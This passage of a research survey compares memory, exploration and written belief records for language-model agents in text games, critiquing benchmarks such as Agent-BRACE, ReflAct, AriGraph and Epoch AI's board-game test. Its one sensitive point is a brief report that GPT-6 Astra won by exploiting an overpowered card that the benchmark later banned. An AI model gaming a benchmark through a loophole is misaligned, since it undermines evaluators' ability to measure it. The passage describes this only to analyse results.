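Two further details make the comparison between models less reliable. First, the quiz prompt asks about the initial state of the game, so an agent that unlocked a box and correctly remembers it as unlocked has to answer that it was locked. This could lower property scores in particular, because doors and containers change as the agent plays. Second, Qwen3-32B's score of 58.55% does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,967, although all the other totals in the table do. That run may have left out some questions.

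It is still plausible that an agent can play well without knowing its world well. A player on an errand has no reason to test every box, and the prompt that Liu and colleagues use during play contains only the latest observation, the inventory, the score and instructions for formatting a command, with no mention of a quiz. But the table cannot show that Qwen3-32B knew its houses better than GPT-5.1 did. To compare them, the scores would have to separate how well a model recalls facts it has seen from how well it recognizes which facts it has not seen, or the models would all have to answer questions about the same log.

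### Why did the memory systems do badly?

The comparison of task success does not have this problem, because all the agents had the same 224 tasks. Adding a memory system lowered task success in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 22 points. Quiz scores fell in seven of the nine. Both increases came with A-MEM, and one of them, for DeepSeek-V3.2, amounts to six questions.

All three are general tools. Mem0 has a language model manage what it stores, A-MEM links notes to one another, and LangMem lets the agent update its memory as it works. Liu and colleagues suggest that such systems drop details when they summarize events, such as which drawer held the key, and don't produce a usable map. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it directly. One test would be to check the stored notes each time the agent gets an answerable question wrong. If the fact is missing, the summary lost it;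 otherwise, the agent failed to retrieve the fact or use it correctly.

*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the explanation. It shares several authors with Task-to-Quiz and tested the same three systems in 15 Jericho games, with about 80 questions on each agent's own playthrough. Adding Mem0 to GPT-5.1 cut its accuracy on simple recall from 76.7% to 43.4%, but raised its accuracy on trick questions, such as when the agent first picked up something it never had, from 46.9% to 92.1%. An agent whose notes contain few events can easily reject a question about an event that never happened. Task-to-Quiz also rewards agents for knowing less, but the effect is visible in *EMemBench* because it scores recall and trick questions separately.

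A-MEM did better. It raised overall accuracy from 44.9% to 51.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 40.8% to 51.4% for the older Qwen2.5-32B, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.1. Some of the gain came from better memory, since Qwen3-32B improved on simple recall from 49.0% to 66.9%. A general memory system therefore does not have to lose detail. Jericho games test memory harder than short TextWorld tasks do, and a weaker model may gain more there from selected notes than from a long transcript.

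A model may also have the right notes and stop using them. In *MemCompiler*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed notes in an agent's prompt at the start of ALFWorld games and measured its attention to them, or how strongly the model weighted that part of the prompt. Attention had dropped by 86.7% by step 29. They also found that smaller models could do worse with notes loaded this way than with no notes. But the notes held lessons from earlier games, so an agent without them lacked advice, not its own history.

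Neither Task-to-Quiz nor EMemBench is strong evidence against explicit state records in general, because the systems they tested were not designed around rooms, locks and inventories, or around uncertain beliefs. In Task-to-Quiz, the notes also seem to have replaced the transcript, so the results don't show how much the notes would help an agent that also had the full history.

### Giving every model the same observations

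A better way to separate looking from remembering is to have a script explore in the model's place. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated home with three connected rooms and twelve objects. In one condition of the text version, the model explores for itself. It moves, turns and receives descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near", and after at most 20 steps it answers questions about the layout. In a second condition, the model instead reads a log from a scripted explorer that chooses its viewpoints to remove as much uncertainty as possible. Every model then works from the same text, as in MANGO.

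| Model | Own exploration | Scripted log | Gain | Points still lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 7.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.8 | 45.6 | 8.8 | 54.4 |

All four models did better with the scripted log, so poor exploration does lower scores. But it was the main problem only for GPT-5.2, which recovered about two thirds of the points it had lost. GPT-5.2 tended to go to each newly discovered door before it had finished looking around the current room, and it often stopped exploring too early. Qwen3-VL recovered only about a seventh of its lost points, and it still got most of the answers wrong with the evidence in its prompt.

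Forgetting explains only some of those remaining errors. Many of the questions require spatial reasoning, such as working out what someone would see from another position, which is harder than saying where a key is. But the models did lose some facts. When Zhang and colleagues had them write out a map after each step, the position given for an object already seen became less accurate in about a third of the checks, for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

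Zhang and colleagues also report that poor exploration hurts performance more in larger homes. In the text version, this holds for GPT-5.2, whose gap widened from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four, but not for Gemini 3 Pro, whose gap shrank from 6.1 to 3.5.

### How much do agents explore when asked to?

The errands in Task-to-Quiz give an agent little reason to look around. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents no errands and told them to explore freely for up to 100 steps. They then measured the share of a house's important places, objects and states that each agent had found. In ALFWorld, Claude Opus 4.5 found 96.8%, GPT-4.1 found 52.3% and the small model Qwen3-4B found 35.5%. The two weaker models stopped well before the limit, GPT-4.1 after 25 steps on average and Qwen3-4B after 19.

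Qwen3-4B explored less after it was trained only to complete tasks. Its average coverage across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a crafting game fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. When Ye and colleagues added exploration practice to the training, the model completed 77.2% of tasks across the three games, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. Exploration therefore seems to matter for completing tasks as well as for quizzes, but the mixed training also taught the model to recover from failed commands, which may account for some of the gain.

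They also gave notes from different explorers to the same untrained Qwen3-4B. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success in ScienceWorld by 11.7 points. Notes from Qwen's own exploration lowered it by 0.9 points, so a record of a poor search can be worse than no record. Claude's exploration covered far more, but Claude probably also wrote better summaries, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

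In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's exploration strategy had little effect on the accuracy of its later answers, whereas the form of its memory had a large effect, especially on route planning. Their agents explored small street maps drawn from 15 cities, one step at a time. These results need not contradict Ye and colleagues. The maps were only 20 by 20 squares, so agents using different strategies may all have seen enough, making what they kept in memory more important.

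### When forgetting stops an agent from looking

Agents often forget and fail to look in the same game. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, researchers classified 47 failed Gemini 3 Pro runs by hand. They found exploration problems in 38 and memory problems in 27, so at least 18 runs had both.

Agents can also see something useful and not act on it. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted solutions in software tasks. In over 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, and these were not text games. But a quiz on what the agent had seen would not detect this kind of failure.

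Forgetting can cause poor exploration. *RLiD* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, playing ALFWorld with only the last two steps in its prompt. In most of the failed games that the researchers inspected, the agent circled among three or four places until it used up its 50 steps, leaving cabinets it had never visited unopened. Judged by coverage, the agent failed to look, but it kept returning to the same places because it no longer had any record of having searched them.

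The researchers then added a short list of visited and unvisited places to the prompt. In a matched comparison, the list raised success at the end of training from 91.8% to 97.8%, or about eight more games out of 134. The difference was much larger early in training (52.2% without the list and 79.9% with it), but at that point the two versions also saw their action menus in different orders. A longer history seemed to help too. Without the list, agents that saw six steps of history instead of two won about 93% of games. Those runs used an older version of the software, however, so the results do not show how much the list adds when agents see more history.

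## Does it help when the model writes down its own beliefs?

The easiest way to give an agent explicit state is to have the model write it. After each observation, the model writes a short account of where it is, what it is carrying, what it has learned and what remains to be done. It then chooses a command with this account in its prompt. If the account replaces the transcript, the model loses access to anything it left out.

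*Agent-BRACE* replaces the transcript with a written account of beliefs about the game. One model, the belief writer, writes a new account from the goal, its previous account and the newest observation. It labels each claim as confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. A second model picks the commands and sees only the goal, the account and the newest observation.

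In one update from a cooking game, the player is in a pantry with a bare wooden shelf and a closed door to the south. The agent types `open plain door`, and the game prints only that the player is in the pantry, has opened the door and is carrying nothing.

| Subject | Record before the command | Record after the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player's location | Pantry (confirmed) | Pantry (confirmed) |
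| South exit | Through the closed door (possible) | Through the open door (confirmed) |
| Plain door | No separate entry | Open (confirmed) |
| Shelf | In the pantry and empty (probable) | In the pantry and empty (probable) |
| Items on the shelf | Unknown | Unknown |
| Player's inventory | Nothing (confirmed) | Nothing (confirmed) |
| Location of the cookbook | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whether the recipe is accessible from here | Unknown | No entry |

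The update handles the door well and does not invent a place for the cookbook. But it lists the shelf both as empty and as having unknown contents, although the game had plainly described it as empty. The contradiction carries over to the next turn, when the second model no longer has the game's description to resolve it. At most, this error leads to an unnecessary look at the shelf, but it appears in an example that the researchers chose to show the method working.

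### Restating the situation before each command

Changing one sentence of the prompt is enough to try the idea without any training. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) started from ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a thought about its next move and then makes it. The paper found that these thoughts strongly influence which action the model chooses. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote nothing before acting in ALFWorld, it spread its probability over several commands. After writing a thought, it put most of the probability on very few, and the average entropy, a measure of this spread, fell from 1.23 to 0.30. Writing a thought can therefore help a lot, but it can do real damage if the thought is false. In one ScienceWorld game, the agent saw a cup of lead on a table, wrote "Now that I have lead", and left for the foundry without picking it up.

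ReflAct instead asks the model to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". In one ALFWorld game, the agent tried to cool a lettuce with the fridge while standing at a countertop, and nothing happened. It wrote that it was at the countertop holding the lettuce, and that the command had failed because it needed to be at the fridge. It then walked to the fridge and cooled the lettuce. The model keeps the full transcript, so the experiment tests adding a state record to the history rather than replacing the history with one.

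The table compares ReAct with ReflAct. The ALFWorld figures are the percentage of 134 tasks completed, and the others are average progress scores out of 100.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 93.3 | 68.7 → 68.9 | 50.4 → 53.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.0 → 66.4 | 49.1 → 55.4 | 29.8 → 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 → 83.6 | 66.4 → 73.7 | 33.9 → 44.5 |
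| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 → 60.5 | 43.0 → 47.2 | 12.8 → 20.9 |

ReflAct did better in all twelve comparisons. Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 36.4% in ALFWorld, but this is a mean of four relative gains. Most of it comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose score doubled. GPT-4o completed 11 more tasks out of 134, and Llama 3.1 70B completed three more.

An ablation suggests that writing down the state did not help by itself. Llama 3.1 8B completed 29.1% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct, 28.4% when it stated only its current situation, and 29.9% when it stated the situation and the goal. Adding a thought about the next move raised this to 39.6%, far below ReflAct's 60.5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has to relate its situation to the goal, as the agent did when it noted that it was holding the lettuce but still had to cool it. The results fit that explanation, but they come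 from one small model, and the instructions compared differ by only a few words.

ReflAct had the model write only slightly more per step than ReAct on average, but the worked examples in their prompts differed more in how often they include text. In ALFWorld, ReAct's example has three thoughts for six commands, while ReflAct's has a reflection before every command. Some of ReflAct's gain may therefore come from showing the model that it should write at each step. The gains were smaller in ScienceWorld, where both examples have text before every command. But they were large again in Jericho, where ReAct's example also has frequent thoughts, so the difference in examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A ReAct example with a thought before each of the six commands would have been an easy control to add.

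All four models are also older than the ones that reason at length before answering. A current model may already work out its situation in its hidden reasoning, in which case the harness only has to keep that reasoning. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, describes results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. OpenAI's adapter may have managed the context better in other ways too. Even so, researchers should now compare agents that write summaries with agents that keep their earlier reasoning.

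### Training the belief writer

Agent-BRACE adds training to the written record. The belief writer and the model that picks commands both start from the same small model, either Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen3-4B. The writer first learns the format by imitating records from a larger model, GPT-5.4 mini. Both then practice on TextWorld quests through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The model that picks commands earns a reward for winning. The writer earns one for winning and others for the quality of its record, including this score for keeping it up to date:

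$$r = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{new}} + N_{\text{missing}}} \times \left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{stale}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

- $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of new facts in the observation that the record captures correctly.
- $N_{\text{missing}}$ is the number of new facts that the record omits or gets wrong.
- $N_{\text{stale}}$ is the number of old entries that the observation contradicts but the writer left unchanged.
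- $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of entries in the record.

Suppose an observation contains four new facts, the writer records three of them, and one of its ten entries is now out of date. The score is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. A separate language model counts the facts and entries. It also checks the writer's claims against the game's true state, which no player could see. The agent has no access to these checks when it plays the test games.

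The researchers tested each version on 200 treasure hunts, 200 cooking games and 200 quests like those in training. The table gives the average percentage of games won.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Model trained to act from the transcript | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE, no rewards for belief quality | 71.3% | 60.8% |
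| Agent-BRACE, writer frozen while the other model trains | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary from a frozen writer | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The full system beat the model that acted from the transcript by 14.5 points with the older Qwen and by 5.3 points with the newer one. But with the newer Qwen, the full system did worse on cooking games (69.0% against 75.5%).

The record helps only if the model that writes it is trained. When a small, frozen model wrote the record that replaced the history, the agent scored lower than the one trained on the transcript, by 7 points with the older model and 17 with the newer one, even though the model that picked commands had learned to use the record. The form of the record also matters. Of the two small, frozen writers, the one that wrote separate, labeled claims led to scores 11 or 12 points higher than the one that wrote a plain summary, though part of this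 difference may come from the examples that taught the first writer its format.

Qwen3-4B's success rate falls from 79.3% to 60.8% in the ablation without belief rewards, but most of this drop seems to come from also losing the rewards for keeping to the format and using the full range of labels. When the researchers removed only the two rewards that rely on the judge, success fell by just 4 points, to 75.3%, and on cooking games it rose from 69% to 82%. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that the writer has to learn from the true game state. However, 75.3% is only 1.3 points above the model trained on the transcript, so much of Agent-BRACE's small advantage with Qwen3-4B depends on the judge.

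The models in these comparisons were allowed different amounts of text. Agent-BRACE can write up to 1,024 tokens of beliefs before every command, while the transcript model writes only the command. The researchers also trained a ReAct version that could reason before acting, and it did worse than the transcript model, with averages of 45.3% and 54.2%. Extra writing alone evidently didn't help, but that version may have failed for another reason. On cooking games, it won 13% with Qwen3-4B and stopped after an average of 41 steps, although a lost game should normally run to the 100-step limit. Its transcript had probably outgrown the context window. If so, the comparison shows the value of a short prompt more than the value of a belief state.

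### Supplying the state and predicting the next one

Training can also teach a model to predict what its command will do. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, tried this with a method called SPA on three puzzles displayed as grids of symbols: Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing a lake without falling into a hole) and Sudoku. The whole grid is visible every turn, so the player does not need to remember anything, but a small model may have difficulty interpreting it.

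Their first change was to add the coordinates of key objects below the grid, such as the player at (4,3), the box at (3,3) and the target at (1,4). This lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 163.9 to 19.6 on Sokoban boards. The second change was an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. The model plays some games, describing the current board and predicting the next one before each move. The researchers then replace its descriptions and predictions with the true boards and train it on the corrected text.

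| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 16.3% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the symbol grid | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| The same, after learning to predict boards (SPA) | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

In Sokoban, the coordinates account for 27 of the 34 points that SPA gained over ordinary reinforcement learning. The game's simulator supplies these coordinates, so this part of the gain is evidence that state maintained by a program helps, not that the model's own written beliefs do. In FrozenLake, learning to predict boards mattered far more. Results also varied by model, and coordinates alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's Sokoban score from 31.4% to 26.2%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

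To control for the amount of text, the researchers kept the sentence about coordinates but filled it with random numbers, and the model's performance stayed low. The prompts had the same format and nearly the same length, so the difference in performance must have come from the correct positions.

Another version, trained on the model's own descriptions and predictions without correction, solved only 39.2% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 52.7% for the version that skipped this stage. Training on its own mistaken beliefs made the model worse, which is perhaps the clearest evidence in these experiments that writing down state doesn't always help.

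Almost all of these gains came from training. Chen and colleagues also tested better state descriptions without training, by adding coordinates to the prompts of the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Its success rate rose from 45.8% to 55.1% in Sokoban, from 68.8% to 73.3% in FrozenLake and from 61.8% to 68.1% in Sudoku. Putting the correct state in the prompt therefore helped even without training, but the gains were much smaller than those of the best trained models.

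### Keeping more than one possibility

A record can be wrong because the model settled on one explanation too early. Agent-BRACE's labels are one way to avoid this. When the researchers allowed the writer only two labels, confirmed and unknown, average success fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with Qwen3-4B and from 72.8% to 68.3% with Qwen2.5-3B.

The labels at the top of the scale were reliable. According to the judge, at least 95% of claims marked confirmed and 91% of those marked almost certain were true. The evidence for the rest of the scale is weaker than the researchers suggest. They converted each label to a probability and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the course of a game. That is still worse than the 0.25 that would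 come from giving every claim a probability of 50%, although the researchers describe it as better than chance. The conversion probably explains the poor score, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero. A player who writes that the contents of a chest are unknown is therefore scored as if it had said the chest was empty.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, store several competing conclusions about the same subject, each with its own probability. When new evidence supports a conclusion, its probability rises according to a rule called noisy-OR:

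$$p' = \min\bigl(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the old probability, $p'$ is the new one, and $\Delta$ is a language model's estimate of how strongly the observation supports the conclusion. If a conclusion starts at 0.7 and an observation with $\Delta = 0.7$ supports it, its probability rises to 0.91. A second such observation raises it to 0.97. When an observation supports a competing conclusion, the old conclusion's probability drops to 0.25, whatever it was before.

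This rule is simpler than the exact belief update but can give quite different results. It treats every observation as independent evidence, so a player who reads the same misleading sign three times becomes more confident each time. If the player finds the kitchen table bare, the probability that the key is on it should fall to zero, not 0.25. The numbers for competing conclusions also don't have to add up to 1. Liao and colleagues accept this and describe the numbers as confidence scores.

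They tested the memory in ALFWorld with Qwen3-Next-80B:

| Memory | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22.35% |
| ReadAgent, an existing memory system | 54.03% |
| Belief Memory | 59.88% |
| Belief Memory, probabilities hidden from the agent | 51.77% |
| Belief Memory, only the likeliest conclusion kept | 28.71% |

Performance fell 31 points when the agent kept only the most likely conclusion. Most of that drop came from discarding the alternatives, since an agent that saw them all without their probabilities dropped only 8 points. But the ablation probably exaggerates the harm of storing single conclusions. Liao and colleagues say that ReadAgent also stores single conclusions, and it completed nearly twice as many tasks as the ablated version. The ablation may also have removed much of the useful advice from the prompt, since it cut the number of conclusions shown for each retrieved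 item from as many as four to one.

Liao and colleagues also built the memory before the test, using 1,500 expert games in other ALFWorld houses, with a separate version built from 3,000. It can help an agent judge where a mug is likely to be or what to do after finding one, but it doesn't record which cabinets the agent has already opened in the current house. The 31 points therefore measure the value of uncertain general knowledge, and the same experiment with notes on the current game could produce quite different results.

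### How self-written records go wrong

A record that the model rewrites every turn can lose information each time, whereas a transcript may be long and confusing but does not change. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving a given fact, a fact from the first turn has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites.

Some facts never enter the record. In another of Agent-BRACE's examples, the player is in a corridor with a closed patio door to the east and open exits in the other three directions. The game mentions the south exit in a joking aside, and the writer leaves it out. The agent then opens the patio door, and the game's next reply lists no exits, so nothing in the prompt shows that there is a way south. The agent could type `look` to see the exits again, but nothing in its record indicates that it should.

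More detailed records would lose less information, but the agent has to read them every turn. *LProp* (2026) describes this trade-off for records of uncertainty. A single confidence score is short, but it omits the other possibilities the agent would need to change its mind later.

The model can also write something false. In logs from *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent named Alice tells her partner that she will continue exploring an office and carry objects to the bed. The model that updates the beliefs concludes from this that Alice thinks the bed is in the office. Written beliefs may also leave out information that the model holds internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' beliefs in strategic games with the beliefs given by Bayes' rule, the principle behind the exact belief update. In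 early rounds, the models' stated beliefs followed the rule much less closely than their internal beliefs did.

A false entry often lasts because it changes what the agent does next. Liao and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing error. Suppose the player in the small house from the first section tries the locked cellar door and records that it "does not open". The player then has no reason to look for a key, so never makes the observation that would correct the record. The full transcript would still contain the game's reply that the door is locked, but an agent that reads only its record would not see it.

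To test whether keeping alternatives helps, Liao and colleagues found 102 seriously misleading entries in Belief Memory and gave the system a mixture of correct and misleading observations about each. It moved the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions, taking 4.75 updates on average. Because the researchers supplied the observations, the test shows that new observations can correct the memory, but not whether an agent that trusted a wrong entry would look for them.

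Even a correct record can fail if the agent does not act on it. In the same logs as Alice's message, an agent recorded that its partner was in an office and then went to search that office itself. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' beliefs and preferred actions as they reasoned about grid worlds described in text. The models reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but changes in particular beliefs did not consistently explain changes in their preferred actions. This is compatible with the strong effect of written thoughts in ReAct, because a thought that names the next command leaves the model much less to decide than a statement about where something is.

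Self-written records can still help in practice. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 agents in a team bomb-defusal game made about half as many invalid moves when they kept a written belief state. But whoever builds the harness should plan for errors in these records, for instance by keeping the transcript available to the agent or having it recheck important entries.

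### Taking notes over many games

Most of these tests last fewer than 100 steps, and keeping notes in order should be harder over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers* benchmark (EBR-bench) requires agents to do this while repeatedly playing a text version, built by Epoch AI, of a little-known, card-based board game. The player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. One playthrough of the test portion takes an experienced person two to four hours. An agent normally plays ten times. The first eight are practice, and its score is the better of the last two.

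Ten playthroughs do not fit in a context window. When the prompt reaches a set length, usually 250,000 tokens, the system compacts it by replacing the earlier text with a summary. This happens several times in every playthrough. The agent can also write files in a notes folder, and compaction leaves those files unchanged. Much of what is worth keeping in them is strategy, such as which cards work well together, but the agent must still decide what to write down and when to correct it, as it would with a record of rooms and keys.

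In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. When Epoch gave the agents a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. The agents could therefore use good notes to some extent but had failed to write equally useful ones themselves, though poor notes were only part of the problem. A more detailed guide later helped more than the first one.

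Generality Labs, a benchmark auditor hired by Epoch, reviewed the test at the end of July. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested that the harness force agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether models do this without being told. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the test doesn't show how much better the same models would play with tidier notes.

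The auditors also suggested turning off notes or compaction to measure what each contributes. Epoch considered this impractical because agents lose most of their context several times per playthrough, so it introduced a learning score instead. This is the agent's result after ten playthroughs minus its result in a separate run with two. At the time of the audit, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

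Epoch presents this as evidence that models have become better at learning through notes, which may well be true, but the learning score does not isolate the effect of notes. Agents in the short run can also write notes, and those in the long run also carry lessons forward in their compaction summaries. The instructions differ too, because agents with two playthroughs have to score well immediately, while those with ten can spend eight experimenting. A more direct test would give two groups of agents ten playthroughs each and empty one group's notes folder after every playthrough. Both groups could still use notes within a playthrough, so any difference in final scores would come from the notes carried over.

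A single discovery can also produce a big gain. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. An agent that finds such a trick needs only one line of notes to reuse it, even if the rest of its notes are disorganized.

More recent models seem to learn a lot more from practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The earlier failures of note-taking were therefore probably not due to a fixed limit of language models.

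Epoch's compaction experiments also bear on whether an agent should keep its raw history. In August, it ran five models with the usual limit of 250,000 tokens and again with a limit of about 90% of each model's full context window. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The other three did slightly better with the lower limit. Summarizing the history can evidently help one model and hurt another, so a result about replacing the transcript with a written record may not carry over to other models.

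## Do maps and knowledge graphs help?

A written summary can contradict itself without anyone noticing, as one of Agent-BRACE's records did about an empty shelf. A graph makes such errors easier to catch, because a program can look up everything the graph records about the shelf. A program can also search a graph for the shortest route to a room, or for exits that the player has never tried. But the facts still have to come from the game's prose, and in most recent systems a language model extracts them.

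### From sentences to triples

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two things and the relation between them. The triple (kitchen, north of, hall) means that the kitchen is north of the hall. In *AriGraph*, Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4 write new triples after every reply from the game. In the prompt, they limit each triple to seven words, ask the model to label its guesses, and specify that anything the player picks up be recorded as (item, is in, inventory).

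The prompt includes an example about a broom. Suppose the graph contains (kitchen, contains, broom), (broom, is on, floor) and (kitchen, has exit, south), and the player picks up the broom. The update has four steps:

1. The model reads the game's reply and writes the new triple (broom, is in, inventory).
2. A program collects the stored triples that mention the same things. This brings up the two about the broom but not the one about the exit.
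3. The model compares old and new triples and lists the ones that the new triple replaces. Here it should list both, because the broom is no longer on the floor or in the kitchen.
4. The program deletes those two and stores the new one.

If the model listed only (broom, is on, floor), the graph would place the broom in both the kitchen and the inventory. The prompt's instruction to keep an old triple when in doubt protects useful facts but also leaves some false ones in the graph.

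The missing key in the small house from the first section is a harder case. At turn 4 the game prints "The table is bare", and the model might write (table, is, bare). The program would find the old triple (key, is on, table) because both triples mention the table, but the model has to detect that they conflict. If it deletes the old triple, the graph no longer records where the key is, or where it could be.

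The same graph can list untried exits. For each room, a program collects triples such as (kitchen, has exit, east) and crosses off any exit that leads to a room the player has visited. After turn 1 in the small house, it would cross off the kitchen's south exit, because the player came from there, and keep the east one. A locked door would stay on the list no matter how many times the player tried it.

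The agent can also type a command such as `go to study`, and a program finds the shortest route from the recorded connections. This requires each room to have a different name. In the *Zork I* maze, where every room has the same description, the graph would probably merge several rooms into one.

### Graphs before language-model agents

Researchers gave text-game agents knowledge graphs before language models could play these games well. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) trained an agent called KG-A2C on 28 Jericho games, one game at a time. An existing tool extracted triples from the game's sentences, and a few hand-written rules added the objects within reach and the connections between rooms. For example, if the agent typed `go down` in the kitchen and arrived in the cellar, a rule added the triple (kitchen,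 down, cellar).

KG-A2C gave its neural network the graph as part of the current situation, and also used the graph to build a "graph mask" that limited which commands the network could form. *Zork I* has 237 command templates, such as "put something in something", and its parser recognizes 697 words, so filling the blanks with any of these words gives about 115 million commands. The mask mostly restricted the blanks to things already in the graph.

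KG-A2C beat an earlier agent without a graph on 16 of the 28 games and tied it on seven. In six of the ties, neither agent scored any points. But the ablations suggest that the graph contributed little. In *Zork I*, the full agent scored 34 points and the earlier agent 9.9, but a version of KG-A2C without the graph also scored about 34. The advantage in that game must have come from something else, perhaps from training on 32 copies of the game in parallel, while the earlier agent trained on one.

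Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht also removed only the mask. They report that the full agent did better on 10 games and worse on 6, but according to the scores in their table, it did better on 9 and worse on 7. In one game, *Deephome*, the score rose from 1 to 29.2 without the mask. A mask blocks words for things missing from the agent's record, so an agent that failed to record a trap door can't name it in a command. The researchers knew this and let some other words through at random, but that may not have been enough.

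KG-A2C also had a good deal of help. It could look around and check its inventory without using a turn. During training, it learned from Jericho's lists of commands that would change the game, and it scored nothing without those lists.

### AriGraph's two kinds of memory

Language models can extract facts from an oddly worded room description without rules written for each kind of game. AriGraph uses this ability to build a graph of general facts about the game world, which Anokhin and colleagues call semantic memory. It also has an episodic memory, which keeps the full text of every reply and links it to the triples extracted from it. A triple such as (recipe, requires, potato) leaves out how to prepare the potato, but the agent can find that in the original text.

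Before each decision, a program searches both memories. It first compares a query with every triple by similarity of meaning and keeps the closest matches. The things named in those triples become new queries, for a set number of rounds. A search for "grill" can therefore find (bbq, used for, grilling), even though the wording differs. The program then scores each past reply:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{n}{N} \log_2 N$$

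- $N$ is the number of triples that the model extracted from the reply.
- $n$ is the number of those triples that the first search found.

A recipe that produced eight triples, four of them found by the search, scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A shorter reply that produced two triples, both found, scores 1 × 1 = 1. The formula favors detailed texts like recipes. A reply with only one triple always scores zero, on the assumption that the triple already contains everything in the reply. If the model misreads a short reply and writes a single wrong triple, the search will therefore never return the original text to correct it.

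In an exploration step, the model judges whether the plan involves finding something. If it does, the program adds the untried exits from every known room to the prompt. The model is then called twice, first to revise the plan and then to choose a command from a list of valid ones. Both prompts include the goal, recent turns, and the triples and past replies that the search found.

### What the scores show

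Anokhin and colleagues tested the agent on three kinds of TextWorld game. In Treasure Hunt, each locker contains a key and a note about where to go next. The basic version has 12 rooms. In Cooking, the agent has to find a recipe, collect three ingredients in a nine-room house and prepare them correctly. One mistake loses the game. In Cleaning, the agent has to return 11 misplaced items to the right rooms.

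The comparison agents had the same planning and decision steps but different memories. One kept the full history, one kept a running summary, and one retrieved similar past replies. Simulacra, from a project on simulated characters, ranked memories by recency, importance and relevance. Reflexion replayed a game after failing, with notes on what went wrong. Every agent had five attempts at each game, and the table shows the average of the best three. A score of 1 means the agent finished the game.

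| Memory | Treasure Hunt | Cooking | Cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Running summary | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Similar past replies | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Simulacra | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reflexion | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
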